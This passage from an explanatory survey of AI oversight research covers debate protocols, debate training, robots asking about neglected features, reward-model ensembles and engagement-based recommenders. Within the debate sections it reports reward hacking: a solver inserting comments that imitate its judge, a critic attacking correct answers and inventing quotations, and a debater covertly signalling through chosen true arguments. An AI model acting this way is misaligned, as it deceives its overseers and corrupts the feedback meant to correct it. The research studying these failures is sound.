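Khan and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to make the AI speakers more persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. A more persuasive adviser is better at convincing judges of a wrong answer. In a debate, the honest side also became more persuasive, and it gained more from this than the dishonest side did.

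Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 replaced their human debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is easy to beat because a judge who always trusts the adviser will be correct only half the time. A judge who answers alone is harder to beat. Debate did better than this when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, though judges who could read the text did at least as well as those who watched a debate. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge saw everything, debate helped little or not at all. Much of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from giving the judge quotations it lacked.

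### Ten discoveries and 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used topics that most people know little about instead of hiding text from the judge. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

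Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after the debate. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants in total. Roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

| Version | Accuracy before | After debate or advice | After discussion |
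|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the rise in the first row is statistically significant. There, 53 of the 92 participants were right after the debate, compared with 38 before. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the true statement, while 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%) abandoned it. People who were guessing the second time would have switched at similar rates in both groups, so the debates probably helped. The final accuracy is still modest, since guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time.

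The 80 people with a single adviser changed their minds more often than the debate group, but 18 gave up a correct answer and 16 gave up a wrong one. This is roughly what one would expect if they tended to follow an adviser who was wrong half the time. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate group. The advantage of debate over advice is less certain than the change within the debate group, because the two groups started at different levels and the final 9-point gap could be due to chance.

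Debate helped people with false beliefs about the general topic (whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%) more than people with true ones (62% to 70%), though neither change was significant alone. People who began with low confidence improved by about 4 points more than those who began with high confidence, but this wasn't significant either. Confidence after the debate was a better indicator of accuracy. Across the versions that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85.

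In the hybrid protocol, each participant read the debate and then discussed it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had told each model to argue for a different statement, so the discussion resembled a second debate. Accuracy rose slightly at both stages, but neither gain was significant. Discussion among people made them more confident but not more accurate. Voting worked better. When the researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three, the majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Both gains were significant, but the researchers formed these groups only in the analysis.

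Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The changes for Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

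Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from a true or false belief about the topic. When the belief was false, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

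### Programs and puzzles that a judge can check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a weaker AI model, acting as judge, can tell when a stronger one has answered correctly. They used 976 programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether an answer is correct, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid of coloured squares. The judge could see the problem and the answer.

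One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. In the main baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic. This baseline is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy because the proposer never has to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. Another baseline gave the judge only the solution.

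The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect answers, which prevents a lenient judge from scoring well. If 70 out of 100 answers are correct, a judge who approves every answer is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, the average of 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones.

The next table gives the change in macro-F1 on a 100-point scale. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the answer for itself in a sample of correct verdicts.

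| Debaters and judge | Task | Debate compared with open consultancy | One critique compared with solution alone | Judge checked the answer: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
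| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered judges' approval rate for incorrect answers by 7 to 10 points.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge to test the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so these five pairings can't show whether one condition matters more than the other.

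A follow-up supports the idea that the gap in ability matters. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score under open consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score after debate hardly changed. The benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The back-and-forth had little effect on the verdicts. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. The result is therefore closer to earlier findings on single AI critics than the title suggests.

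### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies' results are closer than their titles. One title says weaker AI models don't correct their judgements through debate, and the other says debate helps weak judges, but each study found at least one AI judge that improved and several that did not. Each also found no benefit for a judge with about 4 billion parameters. However, most of Carro and colleagues' capable judges gained little or nothing, while all three of the more capable pairings in the other study gained a lot.

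The choice of measure explains little of this difference. Carro and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy before and after a debate, while Elasky and colleagues compared macro-F1 with and without a critic. But Elasky and colleagues also report the judge's score on the solution alone, which is similar to a judgement before the debate, and the gains over that score are still large. Comparing debate with consultancy in Carro and colleagues' data also shows no clear gain for Claude Sonnet 4.

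The tasks probably explain more. When a critic points to a specific failure in a program or a proposed rule for a puzzle, an AI judge can check it by running through the program by hand or testing the rule on the puzzle's examples. It can check a claim about American aviation policy only against its own memory. The commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested scored 85–93% from memory before the debate, which left less room for improvement. Many of the human judges knew much less, so they could learn something new from the debate.

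The protocols also differ in whether the second AI could agree with the first. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters opposing sides, so the judge could learn nothing from the fact that they disagreed. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. If the critic usually agreed with correct solutions and objected to wrong ones, its verdict was useful evidence even before the judge read its reasons. Neither study varied the task and the protocol separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the results.

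### From one verdict to a reward

These experiments measured how accurately judges decided debates between models that weren't being trained on the verdicts. A verdict that is accurate on average may still make a poor reward, because overoptimisation exploits the judge's remaining errors. A debater in training may also learn tricks that no judge has seen.

Training on debates can also improve the arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares two kinds of models, those trained to win debates and those trained as lone advisers. In one test, two models of the same kind argued for opposing answers, each in a single statement written without seeing the other's. Judges were more accurate when the models had been trained on debates.

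Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a reward stays reliable during training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces human annotators. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

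In the baseline, Alice solved a problem and the judge voted eight times on whether her answer was correct. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and received the remaining share as his reward.

Without Bob, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy remained near its peak.

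| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no debate | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the ordinary AI judge and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the extra 2 points because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

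Part of the stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch went to Alice's solutions. Both changes would delay reward hacking. But the debate format seems to matter too. When they weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, it stayed more reliable if Alice could reply to Bob. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests of fixed models.

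Bob found ways to exploit the judge as well. Without a word limit, he wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Bob was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions, but he learned in training to attack them anyway, because he got more reward when Alice lost. With the weakened judge, he also invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They also point to concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

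Mathematics is a favourable test because each answer is either right or wrong. On questions of value or taste, a judge would find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. The judge and the debaters were also similar models, and a person judging a far more capable system might make different mistakes.

### Winning with a selected truth

Different arguments can lead a judge to the same correct verdict but teach the judge different things along the way. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater often has several true arguments that would win, and can choose among them for another purpose. For example, a system arguing for Alaska might have two equally good arguments, one of which also makes a particular airline look attractive.

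A debater with a hidden aim can be described as maximising Φ + λΨ while keeping Φ above an acceptable level. Here Φ is its success in the debate, Ψ is its success at the hidden aim, and λ is the weight it gives to that aim. In one mathematical model, a debater reports a probability in each round and shifts it slightly to convey information about something the judge never asked. Small shifts don't affect who wins, but the information they convey can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

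Holland and colleagues propose having the opposing debater look for small discrepancies that persist across several rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of signalling they studied. A debater that picks convenient true arguments without misreporting any number would leave no such discrepancy.

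## Robots and reward models that act on their own uncertainty

Critics and debates give evaluators more information about an answer. A system can also act on its own uncertainty about the goal, by asking people about what it doesn't know or by avoiding options whose value it can't estimate well. Avoiding those options doesn't take up people's time as asking does, but it can rule out good options along with bad ones.

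### What a demonstration leaves open

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table by guiding it through the motion. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell from these demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to show that they do.

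Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, call such a feature underspecified. They give each feature of the task its own rationality parameter, so that the probability of demonstrating a path τ is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Here φ₁(τ) measures the first feature along the path, such as distance from the laptop. The weight θ₁ is how much the person values that feature, and β₁ is how consistently they attended to it. Behaviour depends only on the product β₁θ₁, which is zero if either β₁ or θ₁ is zero. Methods that use a single β for all features therefore give too low a weight to a feature that the person values but didn't attend to.

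The robot tries to resolve this in four steps:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with simulated demonstrators who pursue the feature or ignore it, and works out which features the person probably neglected.
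3. It names those features in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests further demonstrations.
4. It fits the weights to all the demonstrations, with a high β for the named features in the new demonstrations and a low β for them in the old ones. For the other features, it does the reverse.

In simulation, the researchers started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then added as many as five more. Asking about the diagnosed features generally recovered the person's goal faster than asking about random ones. But neglect didn't always do harm. When the simulated person ignored the cup's height above the table, attending to the other three features still happened to produce good paths.

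The researchers then asked twelve people to teach a real robot arm to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Each person gave new demonstrations in three conditions, and the researchers measured how much the demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best test paths.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in learned reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
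|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Carried out the path it had learned | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature gave a small but statistically significant advantage, while workload and preference did not differ significantly. People who only watched the robot's path often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

The gain depended on the fourth step. When Merker and colleagues gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. People who knew what to focus on had let the other features vary more, and equal weighting probably made it look as if they didn't care about those features. When all three conditions used the special weights, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the robot having information about what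 the new demonstrations were about.

The study didn't test the diagnosis on people, because the explanation always named the right feature. It also didn't test whether the robot could recognise real indifference, since everyone was told to care about all four goals.

### Choosing the next question

When a robot asks for more demonstrations, the person has to repeat a task they have already found difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two paths and asks which they prefer. This is active preference learning, in which the system chooses the comparisons it predicts will be most informative.

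The robot begins with the weights it inferred from the demonstrations and edits them using its diagnosis. It keeps its estimates for features that the person showed consistently, discards them for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of paths with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the person's weights)

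H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the person cares about its distance from people. It could show the person two paths that differ only in this distance. Someone who cares would choose the path farther from people 90% of the time, and someone who doesn't would choose it 50% of the time. The information gain is 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits, where 1 bit would tell the robot for certain whether the person cares. If the robot instead asked about a tilted cup, and both kinds of people would answer in the same way, it would learn nothing about whether the person cares about distance.

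The researchers simulated one robot carrying coffee and another carrying a utensil near a stove. Across 20 combinations of neglected features, the edited starting point beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the stove settings. Only ruling out irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading estimates.

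The robot can also misdiagnose a well-taught feature as neglected. It then discards a good estimate and performs worse until the person's answers supply a new one.

In a study with 12 people, the researchers varied the starting point and whether the robot named the neglected feature before asking. Each change significantly improved the reward learned after ten questions, and each helped more when combined with the other. As in the earlier study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis.

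### What repeated questions cost

Each participant in that study answered 80 questions, ten for each of two tasks in four conditions. Choosing between paths on a screen was much less physically demanding than guiding a robot arm in the earlier study, with scores of 3.8 and 31.7. Overall workload scores were 17.4 and 24.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the physical component, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so there is little evidence that answering questions required less thought than guiding the arm.

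Naming the feature made questions easier to answer and reduced workload. But one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give that feature over the others, and simulations suggest that this is a problem. When simulated people attended only to the named feature, the robot learned quickly at first but got no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. When one feature was neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest drawing the person's attention to more features as the robot resolves its uncertainty about each one, but they haven't tested when to do so.

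Further questions on the same point also become less valuable. In the example above, five answers in a row for the more distant path would raise the robot's confidence that the person cares from 50% to 95%. The robot would then gain about 0.03 bits of information from a sixth question, less than a quarter of the gain from the first, for the same effort from the person.

### Subtracting disagreement from the score

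Developers training a language model can treat uncertain rewards cautiously instead of asking questions. Pessimistic optimisation does this by lowering the reward for an answer when its score is uncertain. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: taking their mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement,

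reward = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 9, 5, 1 | 5.00 | 1.0 | −0.33 |
| Plain and accurate | 5, 4, 3 | 4.00 | 3.0 | 3.67 |
| Flattering and wrong | 9.0, 9.1, 8.9 | 9.00 | 8.9 | 9.00 |

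The unusual answer has a higher mean than the plain one, but both cautious rules rank the plain one higher. That ranking is right if the 9 was a mistake, but if the unusual answer deserved a 9, the user gets a worse answer.

The flattering answer scores highest under every rule. The models have all learned to give flattery high scores, so the variance between their scores is only 0.007 and the penalty is about 0.003.

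Coste and colleagues tested the rules using Gao and colleagues' set-up, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 drafts, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

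These are good results against random errors. Because the flipped labels were random, they didn't give the five models a common bias to learn.

### What each rule assumes

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary that can make low rewards more likely than the ensemble suggests, but pays a cost for departing from the ensemble's scores. The resulting reward is

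−(1/k) ln(average of e^(−kr))

where r is each model's score and k measures how far the adversary can go. As k approaches zero, the formula gives the mean, which treats uncertainty as irrelevant. As k grows without limit, it gives the lowest score, which is appropriate if the reward models could be wrong by any amount.

If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus k/2 times the variance, so λ = k/2. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting k to the strength of optimisation, so that the penalty on variance grows when training pushes the policy harder. They acknowledge that developers could set the two separately.

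The bell-curve assumption fails for the unusual answer in the table. At k = 1, the full formula gives 2.08, whereas subtracting half the variance gives −0.33, which is lower than any of the three scores. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly: with five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance, even when the bell-curve assumption holds. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether its recommended λ works better in training.

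*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. The first trains an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one language model, and the second trains an ensemble of lightweight modifications to the whole model. The third switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much its scores change. The fourth uses a single linear scoring layer and calculates the uncertainty in its weights, assuming that uncertainty follows a bell curve.

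The main test rewarded methods for being confident when they ranked two answers correctly and penalised them for being confident when they were wrong. The linear layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The size of the underlying model and whether it had already learned to score answers mattered more than the choice of method. Making the models larger brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They didn't use any of the uncertainty estimates to train a policy, so a good result here doesn't guarantee less overoptimisation.

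Running several large reward models during training takes a lot of computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one model to predict a range for each score, and gives answers with wide ranges less influence. In an example from the paper, four answers to a request for a brief tip had an average score of 9. A good answer scored 8 and a wordy, repetitive one scored 20. A common training algorithm rewards answers for beating their group's average, so it discouraged the good answer and strongly reinforced the wordy one.

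Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking with their method on three datasets. However, they calibrate the ranges on examples similar to the reward model's training data. As the policy changes, its answers differ from those examples, so the mathematical guarantee for the ranges may no longer apply.

### Errors that every model shares

The weakness of disagreement as a warning follows from simple algebra. Write the score from model i as

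r_i = V + s + e_i

where V is the answer's true value, s is an error that all the models share, and e_i is an error specific to that model. The variance of the scores depends only on the e_i, because V and s are the same for every model. Disagreement can therefore show that the feedback didn't settle what an answer is worth, but it can't reveal s, however large s is.

Confidence intervals have the same limit. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) calculates a confidence interval for each reward, allowing for annotators who differ in reliability. Its cautious version of best-of-n picks the answer whose interval has the highest lower end. An answer rated 7 ± 1 would beat one rated 8 ± 3, because its lower end is 6 rather than 5. The paper proves that the expected loss from imperfect choices shrinks in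 proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of comparisons, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. But the proof assumes that the paper's model of the annotators is correct. If most annotators reward flattery, more comparisons narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors in reward models trained on human comparisons. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. Ensembles still improved best-of-n selection of summaries. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original policy 85.3% of the time when the selection used a single reward model, 87.3% when it used an ensemble built on one pretrained model, and 90% when it used an ensemble built on five.

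Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five models shared. After training, an assistant wrote about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Annotators had not favoured lists, which were about equally common in the answers they preferred and the answers they rejected. Models can therefore also share an error because similar models generalise in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases but can underestimate their uncertainty about answers far from the training data, and optimisation pushes the policy towards those answers.

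Using reward models from different developers may help, but they can also share a bias towards agreeing with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. When a model would otherwise have scored the correct answer higher, it scored the user's suggestion higher in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and question set. Because the rates differ so much, an ensemble of these models would probably disagree about many of the suggestions. The penalty would have little effect when all five gave the wrong answer a similarly high score.

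The robot's diagnosis also misses consistent errors. Someone who misjudges distance might guide the arm too close to the laptop every time. Because the distance would hardly vary, the robot would treat this feature as well taught and have no reason to ask about it.

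## Inferring what social media users want from what they click

Social media platforms learn what users want mostly by observing what they do, rather than by asking them. Every click, like, reply and pause serves as feedback, though few users think of themselves as judging anything. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* that a typical recommender gathers candidate posts, then ranks them by a weighted sum made up largely of predicted engagement.

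Inferring what users want from their clicks relies on the assumption that people choose what they want, which economists call revealed preference. This approach is useful because platforms collect far more data on behaviour than survey answers, and behaviour often does reflect taste. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though some gained much more than others.

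But people also reply to posts because they are angry, click on them to find out what they are, and watch videos they wish they could stop watching. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own use and kept them until the final weeks, even without a reward. This suggests that they didn't want to spend as much time online as they did. According to Boston University's *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, Facebook users whom researchers paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks reported feeling better, and many stayed away once the payments stopped.

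### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. In the paper's model, the platform wants only to make users happy, so its failures don't come from pursuing advertising revenue.

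The user sees one item after another. Their considered side decides whether to visit and wants to leave once it has had enough. Their impulsive side reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. The model has four parameters:

- v̄, the value: what an item is worth on average to the considered side while it is still interested
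- q, the span: the probability, after each item, that the considered side still wants more
- p, the moreishness: the probability that an item triggers the impulse to see one more
- W, the outside option: what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes

The considered side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, the user keeps scrolling for as long as the impulse lasts, which is p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives

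expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't visit at all.

Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5. The user then wants two items per session and gains 4 from them. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
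|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

If a platform raised p in small steps, sessions would triple in length, and then users would stop visiting. Each extra unwanted item lengthens the session but reduces the visit's utility only slightly, and the user keeps coming back as long as that utility is positive. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where utility reaches zero. This could explain why people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

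Quitting requires the user to foresee how a visit will go. Someone who underestimates their own impulsiveness would keep visiting when p is above 0.8, even though the visits leave them worse off, and the platform wouldn't get even the late warning that quitting provides.

A longer session can also leave the user better off. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the session again grows from two items to five, but utility rises from 4 to 10. The platform records five items whether the user's utility is 10 or 1.

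Some moreishness may even be worth having, because content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Utility then rises slightly, to 4.17 at p = 0.29, before falling to zero at p = 0.85.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is an example of the second case. With no impulse, items worth 1.5 with a span of 0.8 produce sessions of five items and a utility of 2.5, whereas items worth 3 with a span of 0.5 produce sessions of two items and a utility of 4. If hardly any content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes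 close to maximising utility.

A platform can't tell which situation it is in from session lengths alone. It could survey users after their sessions. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. It could also count visitors, since longer sessions with fewer visitors are a bad sign. Or it could suggest a break, which an interested user will ignore and a hooked user may take as a chance to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues derive these suggestions from their model, which they don't fit to data from any real platform.

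Users can try to correct the feed themselves by ignoring tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay on it, and examines how much foresight the user needs to steer the algorithm. Skipping a video now to get a better feed later is hard for people who already have trouble closing the app.

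### What a tempted person would choose in advance

In her doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) asks whether enough data on a person's choices could reveal what they would want before temptation sets in. She uses a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. In this model, people first choose a menu while they can still think calmly, for example by picking a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. Later they choose an item from that menu under temptation.

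Each item x has a commitment utility c(x), which is what it is worth to the person in advance, and a temptation utility t(x). Under temptation, the person picks the item with the highest c + t. In advance, they value a menu at

U(menu) = highest (c + t) on the menu − highest t on the menu

The subtracted term represents the harm of having the most tempting item within reach. This harm can occur even when the person resists, because a salad is less enjoyable if they have to keep choosing it over cake.

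The table applies the formula to two invented users and a feed that can contain a science video, a gossip clip or both.

| | Tempted user | Untempted user |
|---|---|---|
| Science video, c + t | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Gossip clip, c + t | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Value of a feed with only the science video | 5 | 5 |
| Value of a feed with both | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 0 = 6 |

Both users click on the gossip whenever it appears, but the tempted user would prefer a feed without it and the untempted user would miss it. Clicks depend only on the sum c + t, so no one could tell these users apart even with unlimited click data.

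Milli proves that this holds for any number of items. For every record of choices, another possible person would have made the same choices but ranked the items in advance in exactly the reverse order. Milli constructs this person by reversing the ranking in c and then adjusting t to keep each sum the same. The argument resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that we can't separate values from errors using behaviour alone, but here the person's error has a specific and familiar form.

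The solution is to ask users which menu of items they would rather have. The two users would give different answers to the question "Would you rather have a feed with only the science video, or one with both?" The value of a menu depends on at most two of its items, the one the person would pick and the one that tempts them most. Ten items therefore produce at most 55 kinds of menu, even though they can form 1,023 different menus. Milli shows that the number of comparisons needed to rank all menus of n items grows no faster than n² log n, or n log n if an approximate ranking will do.

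Her proof assumes that people know what will tempt them and answer every comparison correctly. Platforms seldom ask users for such comparisons, but they do observe some similar choices. A user who mutes a word or sets a time limit is choosing a menu, and that choice gives evidence about their wishes that clicks on the remaining posts can't.

### What a like or a reply is worth

A platform also has to decide how much each kind of action should count. Developers usually pick these weights by hand, such as one point for a like and five for a reply. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) instead estimates how strongly each action suggests that a user values a post, and applies this method to millions of users of Twitter, now called X.

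They treat value as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly. V is 1 if the user values a notification about a post and 0 if not, and the goal is to estimate the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did. Something has to connect V to the data, and Milli and colleagues use the button "See less often" as this anchor. Their identifying assumption is

P(V = 1 | user pressed "See less often") = 0

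In other words, nobody presses the button on a notification they value.

An invented example shows how a system can use one button to interpret all the other actions. Suppose users value half of their notifications. They reply to 10% of all notifications, but to only 2% of those they mark "See less often". If the marked notifications are typical of unvalued ones, users must reply to 18% of the notifications they value, since the average is 10%. A notification that gets a reply then has a 90% chance of being one the user values.

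The same calculation goes wrong for clicks, because people often click on a notification to see what it is before pressing the button. Suppose they click on 40% of marked notifications and 25% of all notifications. The calculation gives a click rate of only 10% for valued notifications, which makes a click look like evidence that the user doesn't value the notification. Milli and colleagues therefore let the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user has clicked on or opened the notification.

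The model was fitted to three days of users' interactions with notifications that Twitter's algorithms had chosen. Before the user does anything, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 that the user values a notification.

| User's action | Estimated probability of value | Estimate that ignores clicking or opening before "See less often" |
|---|---|---|
| Turning notifications off | 0 | 0 |
| Clicking in the notifications tab | 0.65 | 0.32 |
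| Opening from the phone's home screen | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Watching a video | 0.77 | 0.25 |
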